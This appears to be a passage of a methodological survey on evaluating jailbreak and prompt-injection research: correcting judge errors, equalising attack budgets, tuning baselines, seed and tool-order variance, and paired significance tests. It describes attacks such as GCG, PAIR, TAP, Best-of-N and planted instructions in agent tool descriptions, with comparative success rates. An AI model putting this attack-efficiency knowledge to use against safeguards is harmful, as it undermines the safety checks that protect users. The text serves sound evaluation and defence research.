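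Mu's September 2026 comparison of six judges also gives reason for cautious optimism. All the judges that needed a general language model used the same one. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its accuracy was 92.3% on one human-labelled set and 95.2% on the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

One of the two sets left out refusals and contained 73 successes among 330 responses. On this set, another judge, JailbreakBench, classified 85.5% of responses correctly, but more than a third of those it flagged as successes were not. Each set came from a team that had developed one of the six judges, though JADES did best on both. A researcher comparing attacks needs more than these overall rates, because an FPR of 4% could mean 4% under every attack, or 1% under one and 10% under another.

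### Agreement among judges

Adding judges is cheaper than paying people to label responses. Requiring several judges to agree, as Franco did, removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that the judges share.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this directly. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong by the human standard. The paper also measured each judge's accuracy on responses that all the others had misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were independent, this accuracy would be about the same as usual, but for three of the judges it fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

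Voting also did not beat the best single judge in the Garak study. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with the GPT-5.2 reference 88.1% of the time, while Grok-4.1 alone agreed 89.3%.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) describes agreement between judges as a measure of reliability, or consistency, rather than validity. Its twelve judges correlated with each other at 0.61 on average, and they may have shared preferences or training data. Disagreement is more informative because it shows researchers where to collect human labels first.

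### Correcting each arm separately

Researchers need human labels from every arm to check whether a judge is equally accurate in each. The labellers should not know which arm a response came from, and they should see random samples of both the responses the judge passed and those it rejected.

The rejected responses are expensive to check. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses and the judge flags 400. People label 100 of the flagged responses and find 60 real successes, then label 100 of the others and find one. The estimated number of real successes is

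400 × 0.60 + 9,600 × 0.01 = 336.

Of these, 96 depend on a single label. If people had found no missed successes, the estimate would be 240, and if they had found two it would be 432.

With the labels in hand, a researcher can estimate the TPR and FPR for each arm and apply the correction described earlier, *a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), to each one separately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example where unequal errors reversed the order of two attacks, the scores were 42% and 39%. The TPR was 0.9 for both, while the FPR was 0.30 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first attack's corrected rate is 20%, as before, and the second's is

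(0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40.

This restores both the levels and the order. If the researcher measured the error rates only on the first attack and used them for both, the second attack's corrected rate would be (0.39 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 15%, and the order would still be wrong.

The precision method used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* needs fewer human labels, because people check only the flagged responses. In the same example, 36 of the 84 flags are correct for the first attack, and 72 of the 78 are correct for the second. Multiplying the scores by these shares gives 18% and 36%. The order is right, but both figures are a tenth below the true rates because the judge missed a tenth of the real successes. In general, the method gives TPR × *a*, so it can still produce the wrong order if the TPR differs between the arms.

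Researchers also have to measure precision in the same unit as the score. An ASR usually counts requests, while the audit's labels apply to single responses. If 22% of flagged responses are truly harmful and an attack stops at its first flag, about 22% of its apparent successes are real. If it collects ten flagged responses per request and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, but multiplying the ASR by 22% would still underestimate such an attack's success rate. The audit's advice is to collect several flagged responses for each request.

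### When the correction fails

Corrected scores can be very imprecise. Suppose the researcher in the last example estimates the judge's FPR on the first attack from 50 labelled failures. The judge would wrongly pass 15 of them on average, but could easily pass 12 or 18 by chance. The corrected success rate would then be 27% or 11%, although the true rate is 20%. The problem gets worse as the TPR and FPR get closer, because the correction divides by their difference.

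Fiedler shows this effect in the biology test described earlier, where Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 4.8 points. Correcting each model separately gave a gap of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. This avoids the confident but wrong conclusion that the shared correction led to, but the interval is too wide to show which model is better.

In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A check for differences in judge quality between the two models had been inconclusive, because its interval included zero. Failing to find a difference in the judge's error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

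Fiedler had more success with PPI++. This method takes the success rate that people found in a labelled sample of one arm and adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's score on the whole arm and its score on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In mathematics, PPI++ gave a gap of −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. In biology, it got the direction right but put the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size.

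If a judge misses most successes, no formula can recover the true rate from a score of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of problem, and it reported none in one batch, where the true rate could have been almost anything. Likewise, if two defences both score 0% under such a judge, that doesn't show they are equally good.

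Another option is to drop the requests that are hardest to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a reduced benchmark of the 41 requests on which its judges were most accurate, but this raised their average accuracy to only 70%. Dropping requests also changes the estimand, because a defence that does well on requests that are easy to judge may do worse on the others.

If two attacks' scores are far apart, rough limits on the judge's errors may be enough to rank them. Suppose human labels show that the FPR is at most 0.10 and the TPR at least 0.80 in every arm, counted per request. An attack that scores 50% must then have a true rate of at least (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 44%. One that scores 20% can have a true rate of at most 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. The first attack is stronger, however much the judge's error rates differ between arms within those limits. With scores of 30% and 25%, the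 true rates are at least 22% for the first attack and at most 31% for the second, so either could be stronger.

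## What must be the same in both arms?

Two scores may not be comparable even if the judge never makes a mistake, because they can measure different things. Researchers choose how many attempts to allow per request, which requests to test, how the model generates its responses, what the attacker knows and how carefully to tune each method. If any of these differs between the arms, that difference can create a gap in the scores or reverse their order.

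### The best of 392 responses

A 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, by the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K.

The figure of 392 comes from the comparison of 89% and 31% success rates mentioned earlier as a failure of conceptual coherence. The attack with the higher score, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each next word. It drew eight responses from Llama 2 13B Chat under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. The other attack, GCG, searched for 500 steps but then drew only one response, under one setting.

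Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the 500 texts its search produces along the way. Without such a test, the 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Papers also combine results across prompt templates in different ways. Suppose an attack has five templates, and each works on a different fifth of the requests. The best single template scores 20%, but counting a request as broken when any template works gives a score of 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations called "Top-1". They also distinguish scores on the requests used to develop the attack from scores on new requests, which are usually harder to break.

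### Repeating the request unchanged

An attack and its baseline must get the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks on eight models, in which a jailbreak got about 50 tries per request but the unmodified request got one. They gave the unmodified requests 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison. At a high temperature, which makes the output more random, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a published score of 88% on that model, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most of the others scored below 60%.

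The two figures came from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses, but later evidence gives some reason to doubt this. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same model 50 unmodified requests from another list, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature. A classifier from the Generation Exploitation project, which also supplied the judge for the 83% figure, found at least one success for 80% of the requests, while the rubric judge did so for only 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and a higher temperature would probably produce more of these.

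Even the 50% figure shows how much repetition matters, because the unmodified requests scored 0% under all three of the study's judges with one response per request. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who allow an attack five responses report the unmodified request's score with both one response and five.

### Why the order can depend on the budget

Giving both arms the same number of tries makes the comparison fair at that number, but the ranking may change at another. For example, method A might have a 20% chance of success per try on every request, while method B has a 90% chance per try on 30% of the requests and no chance on the rest.

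| Tries per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 36% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 30.0% |

B leads after one try, but A overtakes it at two and is almost 60 points ahead at ten. B quickly breaks all the requests it can, while A keeps breaking others.

The success rate after K tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over the requests, where p is each request's chance of success on a single try. It depends on how these chances are spread across requests as well as on their average. Putting B's average of 27% into the formula would give a success rate of 96% after ten tries, more than three times the true figure.

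Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that which of two attacks scored higher depended on the number of tries. They tested both attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. One attack, ADV-LLM, uses a language model trained to write text that makes a request more likely to succeed. The other only makes random changes to the letters of the request, as Best-of-N does. ADV-LLM was ahead at one try, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries. They led by 83.3% to 66.9% at 200 tries and by 92.6% to 75.2% at 1,000. A second judge gave lower scores at 200 and 1,000 tries, but the order was the same.

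To explain the difference, Feng and colleagues assume that the chances of success per try follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, this gives

success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The more of these there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the success rate grows. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) Going from 200 to 1,000 tries cut the share of unbroken requests from 16.7% to 7.4% for the random changes, and from 33.1% to 24.8% for ADV-LLM. These figures imply an α of about 0.5 for the random changes and 0.2 for ADV-LLM.

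The formula can also predict success rates at large budgets from results at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K, was off by 12 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as unbreakable. The beta distribution has the opposite weakness. It assumes that every request can be broken, so it would predict that even method B eventually succeeds on all of them.

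The budget can also change the order of attacks that learn from earlier responses, whose tries are not independent. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model. One of them, TAP, uses a second model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. On GPT-4o, TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% after 100 calls, so the budget at which two attacks change places can differ between models. Part of Best-of-N's small lead on Llama may come from judging errors, which accumulate over many tries.

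### A reversal with two possible causes

Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna and saw a much larger reversal. DeepInception sets the request in a fictional scenario, and the rewriting attack rephrases it over several rounds. In the first test, DeepInception got one response per request, while the rewriting attack could get up to 25, from five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the second test, each attack could get at most five.

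| | DeepInception | Rewriting | Rewriting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% | 64% | 32 points |
| At most five responses each | 66% | 16% | −50 points |

This shows that the original ranking depended on the test procedure, but not how much of the change came from the number of responses. The researchers reduced rewriting's budget by cutting its five searches to one, which also left it with a single starting point, and a search that starts badly may never recover. They could have separated the two effects by also running five searches of one round each, which would use the same number of responses but keep all five starting points.

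DeepInception's improvement is easier to interpret because only its number of tries changed. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each try, five independent tries would have raised its score to about 85%. The score was actually 66%, so some requests were probably much harder than others, though the figures are rough because they come from one run on 50 requests.

### Curves and single scores

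A curve of success against budget shows where one attack overtakes another, and readers can look at the budget that matches their own threat model. Producing the curve takes little extra work. If an experiment records the try on which each request first succeeds, a run with a budget of 100 also contains the results for every smaller budget, provided the attack's early tries don't depend on the total budget.

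*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and cost in one number. A success at the first query scores 1, and later successes score less, down to 0.8 for one that uses the whole budget. An attack that breaks 80% of requests at the first query therefore ties with one that breaks every request at the last permitted query. The tie depends on the choice of 0.8. If the latest successes scored 0.9, the second attack would lead by 0.9 to 0.8, and nothing in the experiment can show which value is right.

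A shared budget may also be unfair to a method designed for a different one. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into working code, keeps the settings from each attack's original paper. It reports the average number of tokens (pieces of text) per query next to each success rate. These choices are sensible for checking whether a published result can be reproduced, but less useful for deciding which attack is stronger, because an attack that makes 100 short queries can average fewer tokens per query than one that makes a single long query, yet use more tokens in total. A curve of success rate against budget lets researchers keep the design of each method and still compare the methods at equal budgets.

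### Tries, queries and computation

Attacks with equal budgets in one unit can have very unequal budgets in another. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, DeepInception and GCG each submitted one response per request for judging. But GCG searched through 128,000 candidate texts (250 steps of 512 each), while DeepInception filled in a template.

He, Wen and colleagues argue for counting calls to the target model. Every attack that works from a model's responses has to make these calls, outsiders can count them, and providers limit them and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. Calls to any model that helps the attacker are counted separately. The separate count matters for ReNeLLM, an attack that averaged 3.9 target calls per request, the fewest of the methods with a comparable figure, but called its helper model many times to rewrite prompts. No attack that used a helper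 model was the most efficient by both measures at every level of success.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. This puts gradient calculations, helper models and target responses on one scale. The table shows the paper's results for three attacks on an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3. The template attack picks one of eight ready-made disguises at random for each try.

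| Attack | Success after ten steps | Computation to reach 50% success (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75% | 80 |
| Templates | 67% | 41 |
| GCG | 52% | 521 |

PAIR succeeds most often within ten steps, but the template attack reaches a 50% success rate with about half as much computation. The two columns also describe different points on each attack's curve, so the change from counting steps to measuring computation may not explain the whole reversal. The evidence that GCG needs a lot of computation is clearer. On Tulu 3 before its safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50%.

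Which model is more robust can also depend on the attack budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original was slightly more robust at small budgets, but after ten steps the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% to the safety-trained version. GCG succeeded more often on the safety-trained version (67%) than on the original (36%).

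Computation has disadvantages as a unit. Outsiders can't measure it for closed models, and it doesn't reflect the risk of being caught. The totals in *Risk Under Pressure* also include the judge, which processes far more text than the target model generates. By the paper's formula and average text lengths, the judge accounts for most of the computation in a template attack on a model the same size as the judge, but an attacker who reads the responses personally wouldn't need a judge. The best unit depends on what limits the attacker, which is queries for someone using a commercial service and computation for someone with a copy of the model.

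### Decoding settings and the attacker's access

The decoding settings affect how much an attacker gains from repeated tries. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same response each time, so repeating an unmodified request achieves nothing. He, Wen and colleagues used this setting for all their target models. An attack with eight fixed templates therefore had only eight useful tries, however large its budget.

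Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each request under each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature across the whole range. The added randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, so the results moved from method B's pattern towards method A's.

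A researcher who compares two models at different temperatures may therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in safety. If the models will be used at different settings, the researcher should test them at those settings but present the result as a comparison of complete products. A second comparison at equal settings would show whether the models themselves differ.

The attacker's access also has to match. GCG needs the model's gradients, so an attacker can't run it directly on a closed model. Ehghaghi and colleagues imitated this situation by running GCG on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and using the resulting texts on Qwen3-8B. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the small model, but the same texts succeeded on 15% against the larger one. Some of this drop reflects the attacker's loss of access, and some may reflect the larger model's greater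 resistance. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to run GCG directly on Qwen3-8B as well.

### Requests that are really harmful

The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, many of which succeeded without any jailbreak. With one response per request, the success rate without a jailbreak ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Rates this high could mean that the models are unsafe or that the requests are harmless, and the only way to tell is to read the requests.

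Chouldechova and colleagues read some of the questions and found ones that didn't break the providers' rules under any reasonable reading, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Others asked whether the model could do something forbidden but left out the details it would need to do it. A model that replied "yes" and asked for more information could count as jailbroken.

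If a benchmark counts answers to harmless requests as successful attacks, and every model answers them, all the scores rise and the gaps between them shrink. Suppose 40% of the requests are harmless, and an attack succeeds on 20% of the harmful ones against model M and on 40% against model N. The reported rates are 52% and 64%, so a true gap of 20 points becomes 12. But if N refuses half of the harmless requests, its score falls to 44%, and it appears safer than M even though it answers twice as many of the harmful requests.

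Reviewers should check the requests against a written policy before any model is tested on them. Dropping every request that a model answers without a jailbreak would also remove harmful requests that an unsafe model answers freely. The success rate of unmodified requests is still worth reporting, since it shows what the jailbreak added.

### Tuning the baseline

Researchers usually know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it well. If they tune the baseline less carefully, the new method can look better than it is, even when the test is the same for both.

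*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found this problem in research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The standard defence, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each record and adds noise during training. With enough noise, it gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model less accurate. Newer defences lack this guarantee, but their designers claim higher accuracy with good protection against realistic attacks.

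Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr re-tested five such defences on CIFAR-10. The defences are all at least 88% accurate, but none of the original evaluations had compared them with a version of DP-SGD that was more than 80% accurate. The earlier researchers mostly used the original DP-SGD, without later improvements, and set its noise high enough to keep a moderate privacy guarantee. The new defences offer no such guarantee, so the fairer baseline is DP-SGD with so little noise that its guarantee is meaningless too.

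Aerni and colleagues tuned two baselines of this kind. They measured leakage as the share of the most vulnerable training records that an attack could identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of the others. The baseline with 91% accuracy leaked at most about a fifth as much as any of the five defences with similar accuracy. The baseline tuned for at least 88% accuracy leaked a tenth as much as the best of the five, which was also slightly less accurate than the baseline.

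The tuning may now favour the baseline, because DP-SGD received the latest training techniques while the other defences mostly kept their original settings, apart from those that control privacy. Two of the five newer defences also reached 92% to 93% accuracy, which neither baseline matched, and DP-SGD gave poor protection when Aerni and colleagues pushed it to about 92%. Still, their results show that the original comparisons gave no good reason to prefer the newer defences at 88% to 91% accuracy.

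The re-test used different attacks and test records for different defences. One defence scrambles the model's confidence scores, so the researchers built an attack that uses only the predicted labels, and it identified almost three times as many records as the standard attack. For most defences, the most exposed records were mislabelled images. Mislabelling barely affected defences that learn mainly from unlabelled images, so for these the researchers used unusual images from another dataset. The estimand, the risk to the most vulnerable records, was the same for every defence.

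Changing the estimand also changed the ranking. A defence that trains its final model on synthetic images appeared the most private of the five when the researchers averaged over ordinary records, but it was the second worst for the most vulnerable records. Both measurements used the standard attack, so a stronger attack doesn't explain the change.

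## How large must a difference be?

Two arms can differ by chance even if the judge is perfect and the test conditions are the same. An experiment covers only some of the possible test cases, and others would have given different scores. Scores can also depend on details unrelated to the attack or the defence, such as the order in which a program lists an agent's tools. A gap is evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than these influences could plausibly produce.

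Researchers seldom check whether a difference could be due to chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo et al., 2025) reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the attack success rate (ASR) in more depth. That figure counts simple accuracy measures as statistical methods, so even fewer papers used methods that account for chance variation.

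### Testing both arms on the same cases

Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of 400 cases against an undefended agent and on 25% of 400 cases against a defended one. If the researcher drew separate cases for each arm, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 3.15 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which makes the gap 5 ± 6.2 points. The interval includes zero, so the defence may have had no effect.

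Now suppose that both arms ran on the same 400 cases, with these results:

| | Attack succeeds with defence | Attack fails with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without defence | 90 | 30 |
| Attack fails without defence | 10 | 270 |

The success rates are still 30% and 25%, but only the 40 cases whose verdicts differ between the arms affect the gap. If *c* is the number of cases that changed in the defence's favour, *b* the number that changed against it, and *n* the number of cases, the standard error is

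√((*b* + *c*) − (*c* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(40 − 1) / 400 = 1.56 points.

The interval is now 5 ± 3.1 points, which excludes zero. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare language models before and after extra training. Its paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

A paired comparison is more precise because some cases are easy for almost any attack and others are hard. With separate samples, one arm may get more of the easy cases by luck. The advantage depends on how often the arms agree. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 160 cases (90 one way and 70 the other), and the interval would be ± 6.2 points again.

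McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the defence made no difference overall, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way. Forty fair coin tosses split 30 to 10, or more unevenly, only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the result above. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates this probability exactly when fewer than 25 cases change and approximates it otherwise. It also gives an interval for the gap, because a small probability doesn't mean the gap is large.

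Both calculations treat the cases as independent, but benchmarks often contain many variations on one template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction from survey research. If cases come in families of size *m*, and results within a family correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose the 400 cases come in families of 25, and the differences between the arms correlate at 0.1 within a family. The variance is then 3.4 times as large, and the interval widens from ± 3.1 to ± 5.6 points and now includes zero. With families of ten, it would be ± 4.2.

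*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended using paired differences and correcting for related questions, but many researchers still understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Luck that more test cases cannot remove

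A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four defended classifiers, robust accuracy hardly changed. The seed in that test affected only the attack, and one that affects the model's training can matter far more.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small classifiers on images of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no permitted change alters the classifier's output. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but at one perturbation size their certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around an average of 54.3%. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that claimed gains of 2 to 10 points in certified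 robustness, and none gave a confidence interval.

The spread may be smaller in those 11 papers, because Le and Cao trained their classifiers without trying to make them robust, and 28.9 points is the largest spread they found. The problem does occur with real defences, though. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to remove its restrictions. In one test, with one seed, the defence RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and BECON had 27.5, so RepNoise looked better. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times.

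Running more test cases would not have corrected the first result, because the model trained with that seed may really have been safer. A claim about a training method needs several models trained by that method, as well as enough test cases to support a claim about each model.

Agents add another source of randomness because they may act differently each time they run. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* that, for agents that reason before acting, rerunning a single prompt injection attempt changed the outcome up to 35% of the time.

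A stable average can hide such changes. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 ordinary tool-use tasks, rewording the requests without changing their meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the published figures imply that any two wordings produced different verdicts on about 3% to 4% of the tasks. About as many tasks went from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

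### The order of an agent's tools

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied this problem on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a set of hijacking tests. Each of its 400 cases gives an agent a task, two harmless tools and an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. Bounite and Iklassov tested seven open models on servers that gave identical verdicts when a run was repeated unchanged.

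ASB stores tool names in a Python set, whose order depends on a "hash seed" that Python picks at random whenever a program starts, unless the user sets it. Changing only this seed changed 14.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average and 17.0% at most. Its ASR moved by no more than 5 points, because most of the changes cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B had an ASR of 8.2% with each of two seeds, although 7% of its verdicts differed between them.

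The seed affected the verdict only by changing the order of the tools. In all 5,439 comparisons where two seeds put a case's tools in the same order, the verdict was the same.

Listing the tools in a fixed order makes the results repeatable, but the choice of order can change them. In ASB, the names of all the attacker tools begin with a capital letter, and the harmless tools have lower-case names. Standard sorting places capitals first, so the attacker's tool is at the top of a sorted list and at the bottom of a reversed one. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR rose by almost 19 points, from 29.5% with the attacker's tool last to 48.2% with it first. Two other agents' rates rose by about 6.5 points, and the remaining four changed by at most 2.5.

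The order also affected comparisons between agents. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart when the attacker's tool came last, but Llama appeared 12.6 points more vulnerable when it came first.

McNemar's test can't detect this problem. On Llama, 84 attacks succeeded only with the sorted list and 9 only with the reversed one, a split that would almost never occur by chance. If a researcher had run the undefended agent with the sorted list and the defended agent with the reversed list, the test result would have made an effect of the tool order look like an effect of the defence.

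Whether the order of the tools matters depends on the threat model. If attackers can choose where their tool appears, the relevant figure for Llama is 48.2%. If the claim is about an agent with a set of tools in no particular order, it is better to use an average over random orders, which Bounite and Iklassov put at 38.1%.

Many published effects are small enough to raise the same doubt. The paper that introduced ASB reported 39 effects (three defences on each of 13 models), each as a single figure without a measure of variation. Of these, 32 were no larger than 5 points, which is the most that changing the hash seed alone moved any agent's ASR. The hash seed was tested on different models, so the comparison is only rough.

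### How far can a gap move?

Bounite and Iklassov derive a limit from simple counting. In a test with 400 cases, each changed verdict moves the ASR by 1/400, or 0.25 points. If a new seed changes 59 verdicts, the ASR can move by at most 59/400, and it moves that far only if all 59 change in the same direction. The same is true of the other arm, so

movement of the gap ≤ share of verdicts changed in one arm + share changed in the other.

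The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after each tool result, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate (ASR) by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Between the two seeds, 59 of the 400 verdicts changed without the defence and 44 of the 400 changed with it. If every change had shifted the gap in the same direction, it would have moved by (59 + 44) / 400, or 25.8 points, but it moved by 2.7.

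Their margin test turns this limit into a strict standard. The researcher runs both arms with two seeds, and picks the second in advance or at random so that nobody can choose one because it changes few verdicts. The sum of the two shares is the margin. The defence passes only if its effect is larger than the margin with both seeds. If it passes, no other seed that changes as few verdicts can reverse the result, even if every change goes against the defence.

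Five of the 18 combinations of defence and agent passed. The table shows two that passed and two that failed. Instructional prevention adds a warning to the agent's task, and delimiters mark where the task begins and ends.

| Defence and agent | Change in ASR with each seed (points) | Margin (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention, Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | passes |
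| Delimiters, Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | passes |
| Sandwich, Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | fails |
| Sandwich, Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | fails |

Delimiters passed on Qwen3-8B because they clearly made the attack more successful. A clear drop in attack success doesn't prove that an agent has become safer either, since an agent that stops acting also resists attacks.

The test misses many real effects. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's ASR by at least 16 points, while the undefended agent's ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. The defence almost certainly affected the score, but it failed the test because each change of seed altered about 10% of the verdicts both with and without the defence, and the test assumes that all of these changes might have gone against the defence.

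The guarantee does not cover a change that alters more verdicts than the one the researcher measured. Going from the reversed to the sorted list changed 93 of Llama's 400 verdicts, whereas switching seeds never changed more than 68, so a margin based on seeds does not protect against a different sorting rule.

### Averaging over random orders

To detect smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov replaced ASB's tool order with a random shuffle for each case, generated from a number called a key. Once they fixed the key, the hash seed no longer changed any of the seven agents' verdicts. The verdicts still depended on the key, but the researchers could average the results over several random keys.

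The share of verdicts on which two runs disagree shows how many runs the average needs. If a case succeeds with probability *p* under a random key, two runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. When the verdicts vary independently from case to case, the standard deviation of an average over *K* runs is therefore

√(*D* / (2*nK*)),

where *D* is the average share of disagreement and *n* the number of cases. Two keys disagreed on 13.6% of Llama's 400 verdicts. The order of the tools therefore adds a standard deviation of 1.3 points to the ASR from one run, but only 0.5 to an average over eight.

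To test a defence, the researcher runs both arms with the same eight keys and gets eight differences in ASR. If the defence has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The test tries all 256 combinations of plus and minus signs for these differences and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

Bounite and Iklassov used this test on the sandwich defence, with eight new keys and a design fixed in advance. Llama's ASR fell under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. Only two of the 256 combinations are as extreme, which gives a probability of 0.8%, or 1.6% after correcting for testing two agents. The effect was real but less than a fifth of what the margin test had required.

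They also measured how often different tests detect an effect of known size. They took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, split them at random into two arms of six, and made a random set of cases fail in one arm. For the averaging test, they used a related version that reshuffles the labels "defended" and "undefended" among the runs.

| Size of the planted effect | Averaging test, six runs per arm | McNemar's test, one run per arm | Margin test, six runs per arm |
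|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 5 points | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These rates are only illustrative, because all 2,000 simulated comparisons reused the same twelve runs. Averaging also takes more computing, and it accounts only for details that the researcher has varied at random. Because it measures an average effect, a defence could pass if it helps in most tool orders but fails when the attacker's tool comes first. The margin test is more suitable when the researcher can't randomise a detail, or when someone with an interest in the result may have chosen that detail.

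### Attacks that always or never succeed

An attack that never succeeds can't put defences in order, and neither can one that always succeeds. Suppose two defences each stop an attack in all 50 test cases. The highest true success rate *p* that would still produce no successes in at least 5% of such experiments satisfies

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 5.8%. So one defence might let through almost nothing while the other fails about once in 17 attempts. By the same calculation, 50 successes in 50 cases are compatible with a true rate as low as 94.2%.

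Pairing can't solve this, because it needs cases whose outcomes change. Even if every change favours the defence, McNemar's test needs at least six to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%. If an attack succeeds against the undefended agent in only five of 400 cases, the test therefore can't establish by this standard that a defence works, even if the defence stops all five.

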